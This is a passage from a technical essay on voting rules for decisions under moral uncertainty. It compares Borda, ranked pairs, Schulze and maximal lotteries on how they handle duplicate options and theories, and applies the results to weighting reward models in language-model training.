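If the two versions of Kantianism split half the credence between them, flicking the switch still wins. If each of the three theories gets a third, doing nothing wins, even though Sophie may have learned only that Kantians disagree about pushing.

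Repetition explains only part of this, since the two Kantianisms rank the options differently. Adding an exact copy of sophisticated Kantianism turns flicking's lead into a tie. Adding simple Kantianism instead makes doing nothing win, because it gives flicking a lower score than the copy would.

A second exact copy would also make doing nothing win outright. With equal votes, doing nothing beats flicking whenever sophisticated Kantianism appears more than twice as often as utilitarianism. In general, if a theory ranks one of *n* options above all the others, that option is sure to win once the theory has more than (*n* − 1)/*n* (two-thirds for three options) of the total weight. This threshold comes from the worst case, in which the option leads a rival by only 2 points on that theory's ranking and trails it by 2(*n* − 1) points on every other ranking. Whoever draws up the list can therefore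 give any such theory control of the vote by entering it often enough.

The same problem can arise when an agent sets her credences. If she has no idea which theory is right, she may divide her credence evenly among the theories in a textbook. If the textbook has one chapter on utilitarianism and three on varieties of Kantianism, she will then be 75 per cent confident of Kantianism. This is the usual difficulty with treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to prefer one, because the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. Sophie could merge the two Kantianisms before the vote, but she would have to decide which theories are similar enough to merge.

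Equal votes are harder to avoid with reward models. A developer who lists both honesty and factuality has no earlier credence in "truthfulness" to divide between them. The developer has to decide whether the second entry should take its weight from the first or from everything else on the list.

### Whether theories need a measure

MacAskill and colleagues expect to be accused of inconsistency, because they fault My Favourite Theory for depending on how the agent individuates theories, while their own rule depends on how she individuates options. They reply in a footnote that a measure over options solves their problem, but that they "cannot see a way" to use a measure for theories.

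This seems right about My Favourite Theory. A measure makes the sizes of the parts add up to the size of the whole, but My Favourite Theory uses only the size of the largest part, which finer distinctions can always reduce. If the prioritarian curve can vary continuously, every exact version of prioritarianism may have a credence of zero, leaving no prioritarian theory for the rule to select.

Borda, however, already has a measure over theories, which is credence. When a theory splits, its credence is divided among the resulting versions. This also works for a continuous range of prioritarianisms, because the Borda total becomes an integral over the range. MacAskill and colleagues therefore don't need another measure to protect their rule from the splitting of theories.

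Theories are easier to weight than options, because an agent can weight each theory by her credence in it, and options have no comparable measure. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, doubts that there is any natural measure over options that would keep irrelevant empirical details from affecting the Borda result. With theories, the difficulty is knowing how confident to be in each one.

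The book gives little help with this, because MacAskill and colleagues say they will not discuss what credences people ought to have in moral theories, beyond arguing that people should be reasonably unsure. They also allow a "theory" to be only partly specified, or even a single consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. A list of theories could then contain one complete moral system and several fragments of another, and the list itself would not show how much credence each entry deserves.

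Probability theory doesn't settle the matter either. An agent who first decides how likely Kantianism is and then divides that credence between its two kinds arrives at the second row of the table. An agent who starts with three separate theories and sees no reason to favor any of them arrives at the third. Both sets of credences are coherent. Borda guarantees only that splitting a theory won't change the result if the agent's total credence in it stays the same.

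The whole space of moral theories may also pose a problem. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, presents impossibility results based on very minimal definitions of a moral theory. Under these definitions, expected choice-worthiness is undefined, and any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty has pathological results. This includes Borda, despite its invariance to splitting, though agents who vote over a short list of theories may never run into the problem.

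### Uncertainty without theories

An agent could perhaps avoid counting theories by not dividing her uncertainty into theories, as Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020). According to Aboodi's *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (2022), the agent in Carr's proposal spreads her credence over hypotheses about how valuable her options are and chooses the option with the highest expected value. Carr's aim was to avoid comparing units of value across theories, but the proposal also seems to remove one kind of redundancy, since two theories that give all the options the same values are a single hypothesis.

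Aboodi illustrates the method with Inti, who can't decide whether to eat a fish. She has the intuition that animal suffering is negligible next to human concerns. If that is right, eating the fish is worth 1 and avoiding it is worth −1, because she craves it. If she should reject that intuition, avoiding the fish is still worth −1, but eating it is worth −6. Inti thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely, so eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5, compared with −1 for avoiding it, and she should avoid it.

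In Aboodi's dialogue, Inti's adviser tells her that no two hypotheses on her list may have the same practical implications in every possible situation. This rule is close to Gustafsson and Torpman's criterion, and it allows near-copies. Suppose Inti lists three slightly different hypotheses on which animal suffering hardly matters, with eating worth 1, 0.99 and 0.98 and avoiding worth −1 on each. If she gives each of these and the remaining hypothesis a credence of a quarter, the expected value of eating rises to about −0.76, and she should eat the fish. If the three near-copies instead split the credence of one half that the first hypothesis had, eating is still worth about −2.5. Inti, like Sophie, therefore needs to know where her credences come from.

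Aboodi reaches a similar conclusion about units of value. He imagines someone who is unsure whether to maximise a function endorsed by Peter Singer or one endorsed by W. D. Ross. This person isn't thinking about Singer's and Ross's theories, but has no reason to believe that the two functions use the same unit. Inti avoids the problem because she built both hypotheses herself and kept the unit fixed, so her comparison would be no less justified if she called them theories.

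Carr's proposal needs values, so it doesn't directly apply to merely ordinal theories. The nearest equivalent would be to spread credence over the possible rankings of the options. Three options have 13 possible rankings, including those with ties. Each would appear once, so no ranking could enter the vote twice. But if the agent spread her credence evenly over the 13, every option would have a Borda score of zero. She would need reasons to think some rankings likelier than others, and people usually look to moral theories for such reasons.

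### When different theories agree

Utilitarianism and a theory of rights may both condemn the same lie. Whether this should count once or twice depends on how the agent arrived at her credences. If the theories are rivals, at most one is true, so adding her credences in them gives the probability that one of them is true. If every theory ranks X and Y and none ranks them equally, the majority margin M(X,Y) is the agent's credence that X is better minus her credence that Y is better. Tracy is 98 per cent confident that the equal distribution is better, so her 98 versions of prioritarianism don't overstate the case for it.

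Double-counting can happen earlier, when the agent decides how credible each theory is. Suppose Sophie is evenly divided between utilitarianism and sophisticated Kantianism when she comes across simple Kantianism. If it only restates ideas she has already considered, she should divide her existing credence in Kantianism between the two versions, and flicking still wins. But she might find a new argument against utilitarianism in it, and could then reasonably end up with one-third credence in each theory. In that case, doing nothing wins because she has more reason to believe in Kantianism than before. The theories and their rankings are the same in both cases, so Sophie can't use them to tell whether she is counting one argument twice or has found a second.

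The reasons behind theories' verdicts are a better guide. When Tarsney looks for a common scale, he requires two theories to agree about why pleasure matters, not just that it does. An agent could use the same distinction to look for double-counting. If two theories condemn a lie for the same reason, the second probably adds little support, but if their reasons differ, they look more like independent evidence.

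Even then, theories that seem independent may not be. Tarsney notes that moral philosophers most often work by reflective equilibrium, which relies heavily on intuitions about particular cases. If two philosophers adjust their theories until both condemn the same lie, their agreement supports that verdict no more than the intuition they started with, however different their explanations are.

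## Theorems on voting rules that ignore duplicate options

### What independence of clones requires

In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test of whether a voting rule ignores duplicate candidates. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact definitions. A set of options is a clone set if no voter ranks an outside option between two members of the set. Single options and the set of all options qualify trivially, so the test ignores them. A rule is independent of clones if deleting one member of a clone set changes neither which outside options win nor whether some member of the set wins. The deletion may change which member wins.

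The definition refers only to rankings, so it also covers options that aren't copies. In Sophie's trolley case, every theory ranks doing nothing either first or last, never between flicking the switch and pushing the man. Flicking and pushing are therefore clones, although they are clearly different acts. If we delete pushing, doing nothing beats flicking by 60 to 40. A clone-independent rule that follows the majority between two options must therefore choose doing nothing in the original case, even if the switch moves only one way. Such a rule cannot give the verdict that MacAskill and his co-authors wanted to protect, which is to flick the switch.

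Accidental clones like these are common when there are few voters. With three options, two are clones whenever no voter ranks the third between them. With many voters, the definition can be too narrow. If a single voter ranks another option between two near-identical ones, they no longer count as clones and the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Why points for position fail

Borda is one of the positional scoring rules, which give an option a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking. With two options, all of them follow the majority. With three, let first place score 1, last place 0 and second place some number *s* in between. Suppose a share *p* of the weight ranks A, B, B2 and the rest ranks B, B2, A, as in the earlier 60/40 case. A scores *p* and B scores *ps* + 1 − *p*, so B wins whenever

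*p* < 1/(2 − *s*)

Without B2, A wins whenever *p* is above one half. Under Borda, *s* is one half, so one inferior copy reverses any majority smaller than two-thirds. If second place scores as much as first, one copy reverses any majority short of unanimity.

Only *s* = 0, which counts just first places, prevents a copy from helping in this way. But a copy can then hurt the original by splitting their supporters, so no value of *s* makes the rule ignore copies. Berker and colleagues give an example of such a split from the 1934 election for governor of Oregon, where a Democrat won with 116,677 votes against 95,519 and 86,923 for two Republicans, one of whom had lost the primary and run as an independent.

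### Ranked pairs, the Schulze method and instant-runoff voting

Tideman's own remedy, ranked pairs, uses only majority margins. With credences as weights, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the majority margin for every pair of options.
2. Go through the head-to-head wins from the largest margin to the smallest.
3. Lock in each win, unless it would complete a cycle with wins already locked in. In that case, skip it.
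4. Choose the option that has no locked-in defeat.

In Sophie's case, flicking beats pushing by 70, and doing nothing beats both by 20. These wins form no cycle, so doing nothing wins. Splitting the switch adds a second flicking option with the same margins as the first, and doing nothing still wins. In the 60/40 case, B beats B2 by 100 and A beats both by 20, so A still wins, and would win however many inferior copies of B were added.

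The third step matters in Hiring Decision, where C beats A by 40, A beats B by 40 and B beats C by 20. Ranked pairs locks in the first two wins and skips the last, so C gets the job, as under Borda. Suppose a second graduate applies with the same CV as B, and every view ranks the two graduates equally. Under Borda, A's score rises from 0 to 40 and C's falls from 20 to 0, so A gets the job. Ranked pairs skips both graduates' wins over C, so C still gets the job.

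The Schulze method compares chains of wins. A chain's strength is its smallest margin, and an option wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. In Hiring Decision, C's strongest chain to B goes through A and has a strength of 40, while B's strongest chain to C has a strength of 20. C's strongest chain to A also has a strength of 40, against 20 in return, so C wins. Adding a clone only adds chains parallel to existing ones, and going from one clone to another can't strengthen a chain between two options outside the clone set.

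Instant-runoff voting also passes Tideman's test. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the least first-place weight and transfers that weight to each voter's next choice, so the supporters of an eliminated clone move to the remaining clone. MacAskill and colleagues reject it because ranking an option higher can make it lose.

Even ranked pairs passes the test only with a suitable way of breaking ties between equal margins. Berker and colleagues report that Tideman's original version, which accepts any option that wins under at least one way of breaking ties, fails. Tideman and Thomas Zavist fixed this in 1989 by using one voter's ranking to break ties. An agent could use her most credible theory's ranking, but when margins tie, splitting that theory could then change the result, as it does under My Favourite Theory.

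### When more credence makes the outcome worse

Ranked pairs and the Schulze method always elect a Condorcet winner, an option that beats all the others head to head, whenever one exists. Moulin proved in 1988 that under every rule with this property, a voter can sometimes get a result she likes less by voting than by staying at home. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) shows that, with four options, some such rule avoids this for up to eleven voters, but none does for twelve or more. This is of little help to an agent who weights theories by credence, because her credences need not match the vote shares possible with so few voters.

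For moral theories, the equivalent of voters turning up is gaining credence, so these rules violate Updating Consistency. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with the case Tactical Decisions. Jane, a military commander, has to take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), go in moderately armed without attacking first (C), or equip her soldiers so heavily that no enemy soldier survives (D).

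| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| T1, utilitarianism | 5/16 | A, B, C, D |
| T2, partialist consequentialism | 3/16 | D, A, B, C |
| T3, mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | D, A, C, B |
| T4, moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | B, C, D, A |
| T5, thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | 1/16 | C, D, B, A |

Ranked pairs first locks in B over C, with a margin of 8/16, and then D over A, A over B and A over C, each with a margin of 6/16. It skips the remaining wins, C over D and B over D, because each would complete a cycle, so D wins.

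Jane then hears new arguments for T5 and raises her credence in it to 5/20, keeping the other theories in the same proportions. Now D beats A by 10/20, C beats D by 8/20 and B beats C by 4/20. Ranked pairs locks in all three and skips everything else, so B wins. Raising her credence in T5 has moved the result from T5's second choice to its third. This happens because T5 ranks C above D, so the extra credence enlarges C's win over D enough for ranked pairs to lock it in. But B still beats C, so C, T5's favourite, doesn't win. The Schulze method picks the same winners before and after the change.

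Under Borda, the same change moves the winner from A, which T5 ranks last, to D. Working out the winner at every level of credence in T5 brings out the contrast:

| Credence in T5 | Borda winner | Ranked pairs winner |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12% | A | D |
| 12% to 17% | B | B |
| 17% to 29% | D | B |
| Above 29% | C | C |

The Borda winner moves up T5's ranking one place at a time. It can never move down, because the new Borda totals are a weighted average of the old totals and T5's own scores. If D leads B in the old totals and T5 also ranks D above B, D still leads B in the new totals.

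### Young's axioms and the case for Borda

The economist Peyton Young gave a more general argument for Borda in 1974. His central axiom, consistency, requires that if two separate groups of voters would each choose an option, they also choose it when voting together. Young later showed that essentially only the positional scoring rules satisfy consistency and treat all voters and all options alike.

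Among these rules, only Borda satisfies a second axiom, Cancellation, which requires all options to tie whenever every pair is evenly matched. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, an agent has 50 per cent credence in the ranking A, B, C and 50 per cent in C, B, A. Cancellation makes all three options equally good, though someone might favour B as the safe compromise. MacAskill and colleagues defend the axiom on the grounds that an agent who is neutral about risk elsewhere should be neutral here too. Rules that use only majority margins, such as ranked pairs, also treat these options as tied, so Borda's advantage over them is consistency.

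For a single agent, the two groups can be two sets of credences that she might have after learning something. Suppose Jason, the manager in Hiring Decision, will read a report tomorrow that is equally likely to leave him with either of two sets:

- The credences in the original case, with which ranked pairs selects C.
- A credence of 55 per cent in a view that ranks C, B, A and 45 per cent in the non-consequentialist view, which ranks B, C, A. C beats both rivals here.

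Jason will therefore hire C whatever is in the report. If his credences are coherent, today's are the average of the two sets. On that average, B beats C by 52.5 to 47.5 and beats A by 65 to 35, so if he must decide today, he will hire B under any rule that elects Condorcet winners. Borda selects C both today and tomorrow, with totals today of 65 for C, 35 for B and −100 for A.

### Which failure is worse

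Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove that no rule without randomisation satisfies both consistency and independence of clones, given a few mild conditions, such as that adding one suitable voter can always break a tie. Updating Consistency is weaker than consistency, so this theorem doesn't exclude a clone-proof rule that satisfies Updating Consistency. Moulin's theorem does exclude such a rule if it always elects Condorcet winners.

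MacAskill and colleagues treat Updating Consistency as a necessary condition, so they keep Borda despite its sensitivity to clones. They argue that people's credences in moral theories often change, whereas electorates rarely vary in size. Condorcet rules make tactical voting harder, but tactical voting doesn't arise with moral theories.

But options change at least as often as credences do, and Borda's failures occur in simpler situations than those of Condorcet rules. Under a Condorcet rule, Updating Consistency can fail only if there is no Condorcet winner before the change, after it, or both. If D beat every rival before and B beat every rival after, a theory that prefers D to B could not have caused the switch, since its added credence would have widened D's lead over B. Consistency also can't fail when the same option is the Condorcet winner for both groups. Borda can fail with clones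 even without a cycle, as it does in the trolley case and the 60/40 case.

How often cycles occur depends on the number of options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) reports simulations of 15 voters with preferences drawn from a model common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed in 98 per cent of simulations with three options and 59 per cent of those with 50. Nobody has comparable figures for moral theories, whose rankings may be less alike than those of voters in one country.

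Borda seems the better choice for an agent who faces a few well-separated options and is still revising her moral views. A rule that ignores duplicates seems better for a training program that fixes its reward models' weights in advance and samples many responses to each prompt, because copies are then common and the weights rarely change. Berker and colleagues similarly note that drafts of a text and versions of a language model are much easier to copy than political candidates. A developer who does adjust the weights could still be surprised, because under ranked pairs, giving an honesty model more weight could produce a response that model ranks lower.

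### Which of the clones should win

Independence of clones doesn't determine which member of a winning clone set is chosen. The choice hardly matters if the clones are two flicks of a switch, but it matters a great deal if they are flicking and pushing. Composition consistency, a stronger property that Gilbert Laffond and colleagues introduced in 1996, determines the choice by requiring a rule to give the same result in two stages as it does when all the options compete at once. The first stage applies the rule to the clone sets, each treated as a single option, and the second applies it to the members of the winning set.

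Berker and colleagues prove that composition consistency implies independence of clones, and they show with twelve voters that the reverse does not hold.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A1, A2, B, C |
| 2 | A2, A1, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A2, A1 |
| 3 | C, A2, A1, B |

A1 and A2 are clones. If they are merged into one option, instant-runoff voting eliminates C and elects the merged option by 8 votes to 4. Nine of the twelve voters prefer A2 to A1, so composition consistency requires A2 to win. But when all four options are on the ballot, A2 has the fewest first-place votes and is eliminated first, and A1 eventually wins. This result violates composition consistency but satisfies independence of clones, which requires only that one of the clones win in both cases.

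The Schulze method also fails. In another of their examples, 8 of 15 voters prefer one clone to the other, yet the clones tie because the strongest chains between them run through outside options and are equally strong in both directions. Ranked pairs passes if a fixed voter breaks ties.

Berker and colleagues also provide a procedure that makes any rule that treats all options alike composition-consistent. It arranges the clone sets in a tree and applies the rule at each branching, starting with the largest groups. Applied to Borda in the 60/40 case, the procedure groups B with B2, and A wins. They warn, however, that it does not preserve participation, the property that voters never get a worse result by voting, because a new voter can break up a clone set. If the agent moves 1 per cent of her credence to a theory that ranks B2, A, B, then B and B2 are no longer clones and the ordinary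 Borda count applies. B then wins by about 77 to 40, even though the new theory ranks B last. The procedure therefore makes Borda independent of clones, but the resulting rule no longer satisfies Updating Consistency.

### Choosing by lottery

Randomising can avoid the conflict. A maximal lottery assigns each option a probability such that no other option or lottery beats it in expected majority margin. It is an optimal way to randomise in a game where two players each name an option, and the player whose option loses the majority vote pays the other the majority margin. John von Neumann's minimax theorem therefore guarantees that a maximal lottery exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 1.

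In Hiring Decision, the maximal lottery gives A a 20 per cent chance of the job and B and C 40 per cent each. If a second graduate with B's CV applies, the two graduates share B's 40 per cent, and the chances of A and C stay the same. The same logic applies in rock-paper-scissors, where a second, identical way to play rock would give nobody a reason to play rock more often.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule satisfying both composition consistency and a form of consistency for lotteries, which requires that a lottery chosen by each of two groups also be among those chosen by the groups together. The second condition follows directly from the definition of maximal lotteries, because a lottery with no negative expected margin against any option in either group has none in the combined group. The proof uses the share of voters who hold each ranking, and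 credences enter a vote in the same way. Brandl and Brandt have since extended the theorem to elections with a finite number of voters.

Randomising does not remove the oddity in Jason's choice. On today's credences B is the Condorcet winner, so he hires B for certain. Tomorrow he will either hire C for certain or hold the lottery above. Consistency is satisfied because it applies only when both possible sets of credences lead to the same choice, and they no longer do. Randomising reconciles the axioms by turning some clear decisions into lotteries.

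Maximal lotteries do better with Tactical Decisions. The columns here follow T5's ranking, from best to worst:

| Credence in T5 | C | D | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| 5/20 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 0 |

Raising the credence in T5 gives its top-ranked option a chance of being chosen, removes the chance of its lowest-ranked option, and leaves the chance of getting one of its top two at 3/7, so the result is no worse by T5's ranking.

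Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, prove a general result of this kind. When a theory gains credence, the new lottery does at least as well as the old one on the new credences, and no better on the old credences. By that theory's ranking, a draw from the new lottery must therefore be at least as likely to be better than a draw from the old one as to be worse.

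The result depends on this way of comparing lotteries. A stricter test requires the new lottery to offer at least as high a chance of the theory's best option, of one of its best two, and so on down the ranking. The new lottery passes this test in Jane's case, but *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* shows that no rule that always elects Condorcet winners can guarantee a pass once there are four options and twelve voters. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) draws the same contrast between the two comparisons. A merely ordinal theory ranks options and may not rank lotteries, so an agent who relies on the more lenient comparison has to add it to the theory herself.

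Many people would also object to settling a serious moral question by lottery. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig think lotteries suit frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch. Language models are a more natural application, since they already sample their responses from a probability distribution.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose training a model so that this distribution is a maximal lottery over responses. An existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce responses that people prefer to those of the strongest possible opponent. They prove that this method aims at a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two responses pick one at random.

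In their main experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues ask for a favourite colour. Three-fifths of a simulated population rank blue, red, green, and two-fifths rank red, green, blue. They present green as an irrelevant alternative, but it is also an inferior clone of red, so the experiment reproduces the 60/40 case exactly. They trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. With only red and blue available, models trained with a standard reward model and with the maximal-lottery method both chose blue. Adding green switched the standard model almost entirely to red, while the maximal-lottery model still chose blue. When the population's preferences formed a cycle, the maximal-lottery model chose each colour about a third of the time, and the standard model settled on one of them.

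These results confirm that the Borda reversal can still occur after training, and that a clone-proof objective can prevent it. However, the options were single words and the voters were simulated people. The same mathematics would apply to principle reward models, with each model's weight replacing a share of the population, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### Maskin's weaker independence condition

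A theorem by Maskin seems to point the other way. He argues that Borda is the voting rule that prevents spoilers while still taking account of how strongly people prefer one option to another. Arrow's independence condition says that the collective ranking of *x* and *y* may depend only on how each voter ranks those two. Maskin's weaker version lets it also depend on how many options each voter places between them. Borda satisfies this version because the gap between two options' scores on a ranking depends only on which is higher and how many options lie between them.

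Maskin proves that Borda is the only continuous rule that ranks all the options and satisfies both this condition and several others that almost every familiar rule meets. The others include equal treatment of voters, equal treatment of options, and a much weaker version of Young's consistency.

Ruling out spoilers in Maskin's sense does not make a rule clone-proof. Maskin keeps the set of candidates fixed and treats a candidate who doesn't run as if everyone ranked them last. A spoiler is then a candidate who changes the result between two others when some voters move the spoiler from last place to first. In the 60/40 case, no voter ranks B2 first. The 40 per cent who prefer B move B2 from last place to between B and A, which changes the number of options between them. Maskin's condition therefore allows the result between A and B to change, as it does under Borda.

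### Repeated voters

All these properties concern duplicated options, so none of them prevents a redundant theory or reward model from counting twice when every entry on a list gets an equal vote. Brandl and Brandt's definition of a voting rule even includes a continuity condition meant to let overwhelmingly large groups of voters decide the outcome, and a model entered often enough is such a group.

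Replacing Borda with a clone-proof rule can make this problem worse. If Sophie gives utilitarianism and sophisticated Kantianism one vote each, doing nothing and flicking tie head to head. Adding an exact copy of sophisticated Kantianism makes doing nothing win outright under ranked pairs but produces only a tie under Borda.

The difference grows with the number of options. Under ranked pairs, the Schulze method, instant-runoff voting or maximal lotteries, a model's favourite response is certain to win if the model has more than half the weight. Under Borda with eight responses, the model needs more than seven-eighths of the weight to guarantee a win. If four other models have one vote each, a developer would have to enter the same model five times to guarantee that its favourite wins under the clone-proof rules, and 29 times under Borda with those eight responses.

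## Weighting options by their size or support

Duplicates can change a Borda result because each copy adds another head-to-head contest and every contest counts equally. A repair less drastic than switching to another rule is to keep Borda's sum of majority margins but give each contest a weight:

S(a) = Σ_b w(b) × M(a,b)

The weight w(b) belongs to *b*, the option that *a* is compared with, and the weights sum to 1. Equal weights give ordinary Borda scores, scaled down. If two tied copies replace an option and split its weight, every other option gets the same total from the pair as it got from the original. MacAskill and colleagues base the weights on the options' sizes, and Nehring bases them on the votes.

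### Giving each option a size

MacAskill and colleagues call their weights a measure. Every option has a size, the sizes of separate options add together, and the whole set has size 1. An option's Borda score on a theory is the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it.

Suppose the three options in Sophie's trolley case start with equal sizes, and the two ways of flicking the switch split one option's size between them.

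| Option | Size before | Score before | Size after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 1/3 | 13⅓ | 1/3 | 13⅓ |
| Flicking | 1/3 | 16⅔ | 1/6 each | 16⅔ each |
| Pushing | 1/3 | −30 | 1/3 | −30 |

Doing nothing beats both flicking and pushing by 20, so it scores 20/3 + 20/3 before flicking is split into two options. After the split it scores 20/6 + 20/6 + 20/3, which is the same total. Flicking wins either way, so Sophie no longer has to find out whether the switch moves in both directions.

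The rule still satisfies Updating Consistency because sizes don't depend on credences. Each option's total is still a credence-weighted average of fixed scores, so raising the credence in a theory can only move the result in that theory's favour.

A measure also lets the rule handle infinitely many options. If Sophie could flick the switch at any of infinitely many moments, there might be infinitely many options ranked below a given one, so counting them would not give a finite number. If those options have sizes of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, their sizes add up to 1/2.

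Weighting options by size also fixes variance rescaling. In the four-option example where D turned out to be two options, each option starts with size 1/4, and each version of D gets 1/8. If we weight each score by its option's size when calculating the variance, the variance stays at 54 for both theories, so splitting D can't change the winner.

### Inferior copies still help the original

The measure works less well when every voter ranks the copy slightly below the original. In the 60/40 case, voters with 60 per cent of the weight prefer A to B, and B2 is a slightly worse version of B. Suppose A has size 1/2 and the two versions of B have size 1/4 each. As a fraction of the total weight, A's margin over each version of B is 0.2, and B's margin over B2 is 1.

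- A scores 0.2/4 + 0.2/4 = 0.10.
- B scores −0.2/2 + 1/4 = 0.15.
- B2 scores −0.2/2 − 1/4 = −0.35.

B wins, as it did when the options had no sizes. Sharing B's size between the versions stops A from gaining anything extra, but B still gets credit for beating its own inferior copy.

If A has size *a* and B2 has size *s*, then A scores 0.2 × (1 − *a*) and B scores *s* − 0.2*a*. B therefore overtakes A when *s* is greater than 0.2, whatever the size of A. In general, B overtakes A when the total size of B's inferior copies exceeds A's majority margin over B.

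Under ordinary Borda, enough inferior copies can reverse any majority short of unanimity. A measure limits this damage because the copies must fit within B's original size. If that size was 1/2, they can reverse only margins below 0.5, or majorities below 75 per cent.

Splitting A in the same way doesn't always restore the balance. If A and B each come in very many versions, and all the voters agree on the order of the versions within each group, the best version of each gains almost the whole size of its group. The best version of A then leads the best version of B by the original 0.2, plus A's size, minus B's. The best version of B therefore wins if B's versions make up more than 0.6 of the total, even though voters with 60 per cent of the weight still prefer every version of A to every version of B.

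A measure can't prevent this because it gives each option's size but not which options are versions of the same thing. After the split, B and B2 are two options of size 1/4. Variance rescaling avoids this problem because it treats near-copies almost like exact copies. The repair is therefore weakest for merely ordinal theories, for which MacAskill and colleagues recommend Borda.

### Where the sizes come from

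MacAskill explained size to Muehlhauser by saying that drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking tea with one's left hand at three o'clock tomorrow. The second option is smaller because it is part of the first. But Sophie also has to compare doing nothing with pushing a man off a bridge, and neither of those options contains the other.

MacAskill and colleagues note that their argument would work equally well if the three options had unequal sizes. Splitting an option would indeed still change nothing, but the sizes affect which option wins. Flicking beats doing nothing only if pushing has more than two-sevenths of the total size, and the one-third they assume is not far above that. If doing nothing has size 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each, doing nothing wins by 10 to 7.5. There are many ways to do nothing and few ways to push someone onto a track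 at the right moment, so if size tracked the number of physical possibilities, doing nothing would probably win and the five people would die.

This kind of dependence on irrelevant empirical details led Tarsney to doubt that a natural measure exists. A longer railing or a stiffer switch could change the options' sizes without changing anything relevant to a moral theory.

Sophie could instead give every morally distinct option the same size and treat options that all her theories rank equally as one. The two flicks would then share a size of 1/3, and flicking would win. But suppose flicking right scratches the paint, and 1 of the 30 percentage points she gives sophisticated Kantianism goes to a version that objects to this. There are now four distinct options with size 1/4 each. Doing nothing scores 15 and flicking left scores 12.75, so a trivial worry held with 1 per cent credence has changed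 which option wins. If that worry has more than 10 per cent credence, flicking left wins again.

Sampling from a language model sets a measure over responses, even if the developer doesn't choose one. If the model would give a certain response half the time, about half of a large batch will be copies of it. A response's average majority margin against the batch then approximates a score in which each response's size is the model's probability of producing it. The copies are appropriate on this measure, since the repeated response has size 1/2. But these sizes depend on the model's output probabilities, which change during training. A developer who wants duplicates to count only once needs to base the sizes on something else, such as how similar the texts are.

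### Does Borda assume strengths that a ranking lacks?

Tarsney has a more basic objection, which would apply even if the right sizes were known. He questions why coming third from last should earn exactly twice as many points as coming second from last when a theory doesn't specify the gaps between options. Maskin reads ranks as clues to strength of preference, but this doesn't help with merely ordinal theories, so Tarsney concludes that Borda treats them as if they had hidden gap sizes.

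Borda scoring can be defended without appealing to strength of preference. The option third from last earns twice as much as the option second from last because it wins two contests instead of one, and a contest requires only a judgment about which option is better. But adding up contests requires a view about how much each should count, and weighting options by size makes this more obvious. With the sizes used in the 60/40 case, a theory that ranks A, B, B2 gives them scores of 0.5, −0.25 and −0.75. The gap between A and B is one and a half times the gap between B and B2, and that ratio comes entirely from the sizes, since the theory supplies only the order.

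The objection applies more strongly to how MacAskill and colleagues eventually treat ties. To combine ordinal theories with theories that specify how much better one option is than another, they tentatively suggest rescaling every ordinal theory's Borda scores to the same variance. This doesn't change the relative influence of theories without ties, but it gives more influence to a theory that has them. Tarsney replies that a ranking has no variance, so the amendment openly treats ranks as quantities.

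The amendment also changes the trolley case. Simple Kantianism ranks flicking and pushing equally, so its scores have only three-quarters of the variance of the other two theories' scores. Equalizing the variances multiplies its scores by about 1.15. Doing nothing then wins with 16.4 to flicking's 15.1, even before flicking the switch is split into several options. This is the result that the measure was meant to prevent.

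MacAskill and colleagues regard rescaled Borda scores as a way of reaching a decision when the theories provide no common scale, not as a measure of how choice-worthy the options are. This answers the objection that the scores misdescribe the theories, but a decision procedure can still be arbitrary. In Sophie's case, the choice between two reasonable ways of handling a tie determines whether five people die.

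### Sizes for every conceivable option

The Broad version of Borda, which scores each option against every conceivable option, gives much better protection against duplicates. The slightly worse B2 was already conceivable before it became available, so adding it to the list changes no scores. The same is true of tied copies, other inferior copies and options that aren't copies at all. Because there are infinitely many conceivable options, the Broad version can't score any of them without a measure.

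The drawback is that the result then depends almost entirely on the measure. Suppose A and B are very small parts of everything conceivable. Let *g* be the total size of the options that the 60 per cent rank between A and B, and *h* the total size of those that the 40 per cent rank between B and A. B wins when 0.4*h* is greater than 0.6*g*, so the minority prevails if *h* is more than one and a half times *g*. The Broad version therefore treats the distance between two options in a ranking as the total size of the options between them, which is very close to what Tarsney objects to.

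Even to approximate the scores, the agent would need to know what percentage of all possible options each theory ranks below the one she is considering. This is partly why MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Narrow version, which needs sizes only for the options she is choosing among.

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected to Lockhart's range normalisation because it sets a new scale for each decision, so the same gap between two options could count equally for two theories in one decision and unequally in another. MacAskill and colleagues expect the same objection to the Narrow version. They repeat their earlier answer that the rule doesn't describe how the theories really compare, so it can't be inconsistent about that.

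### Weighting options by their support

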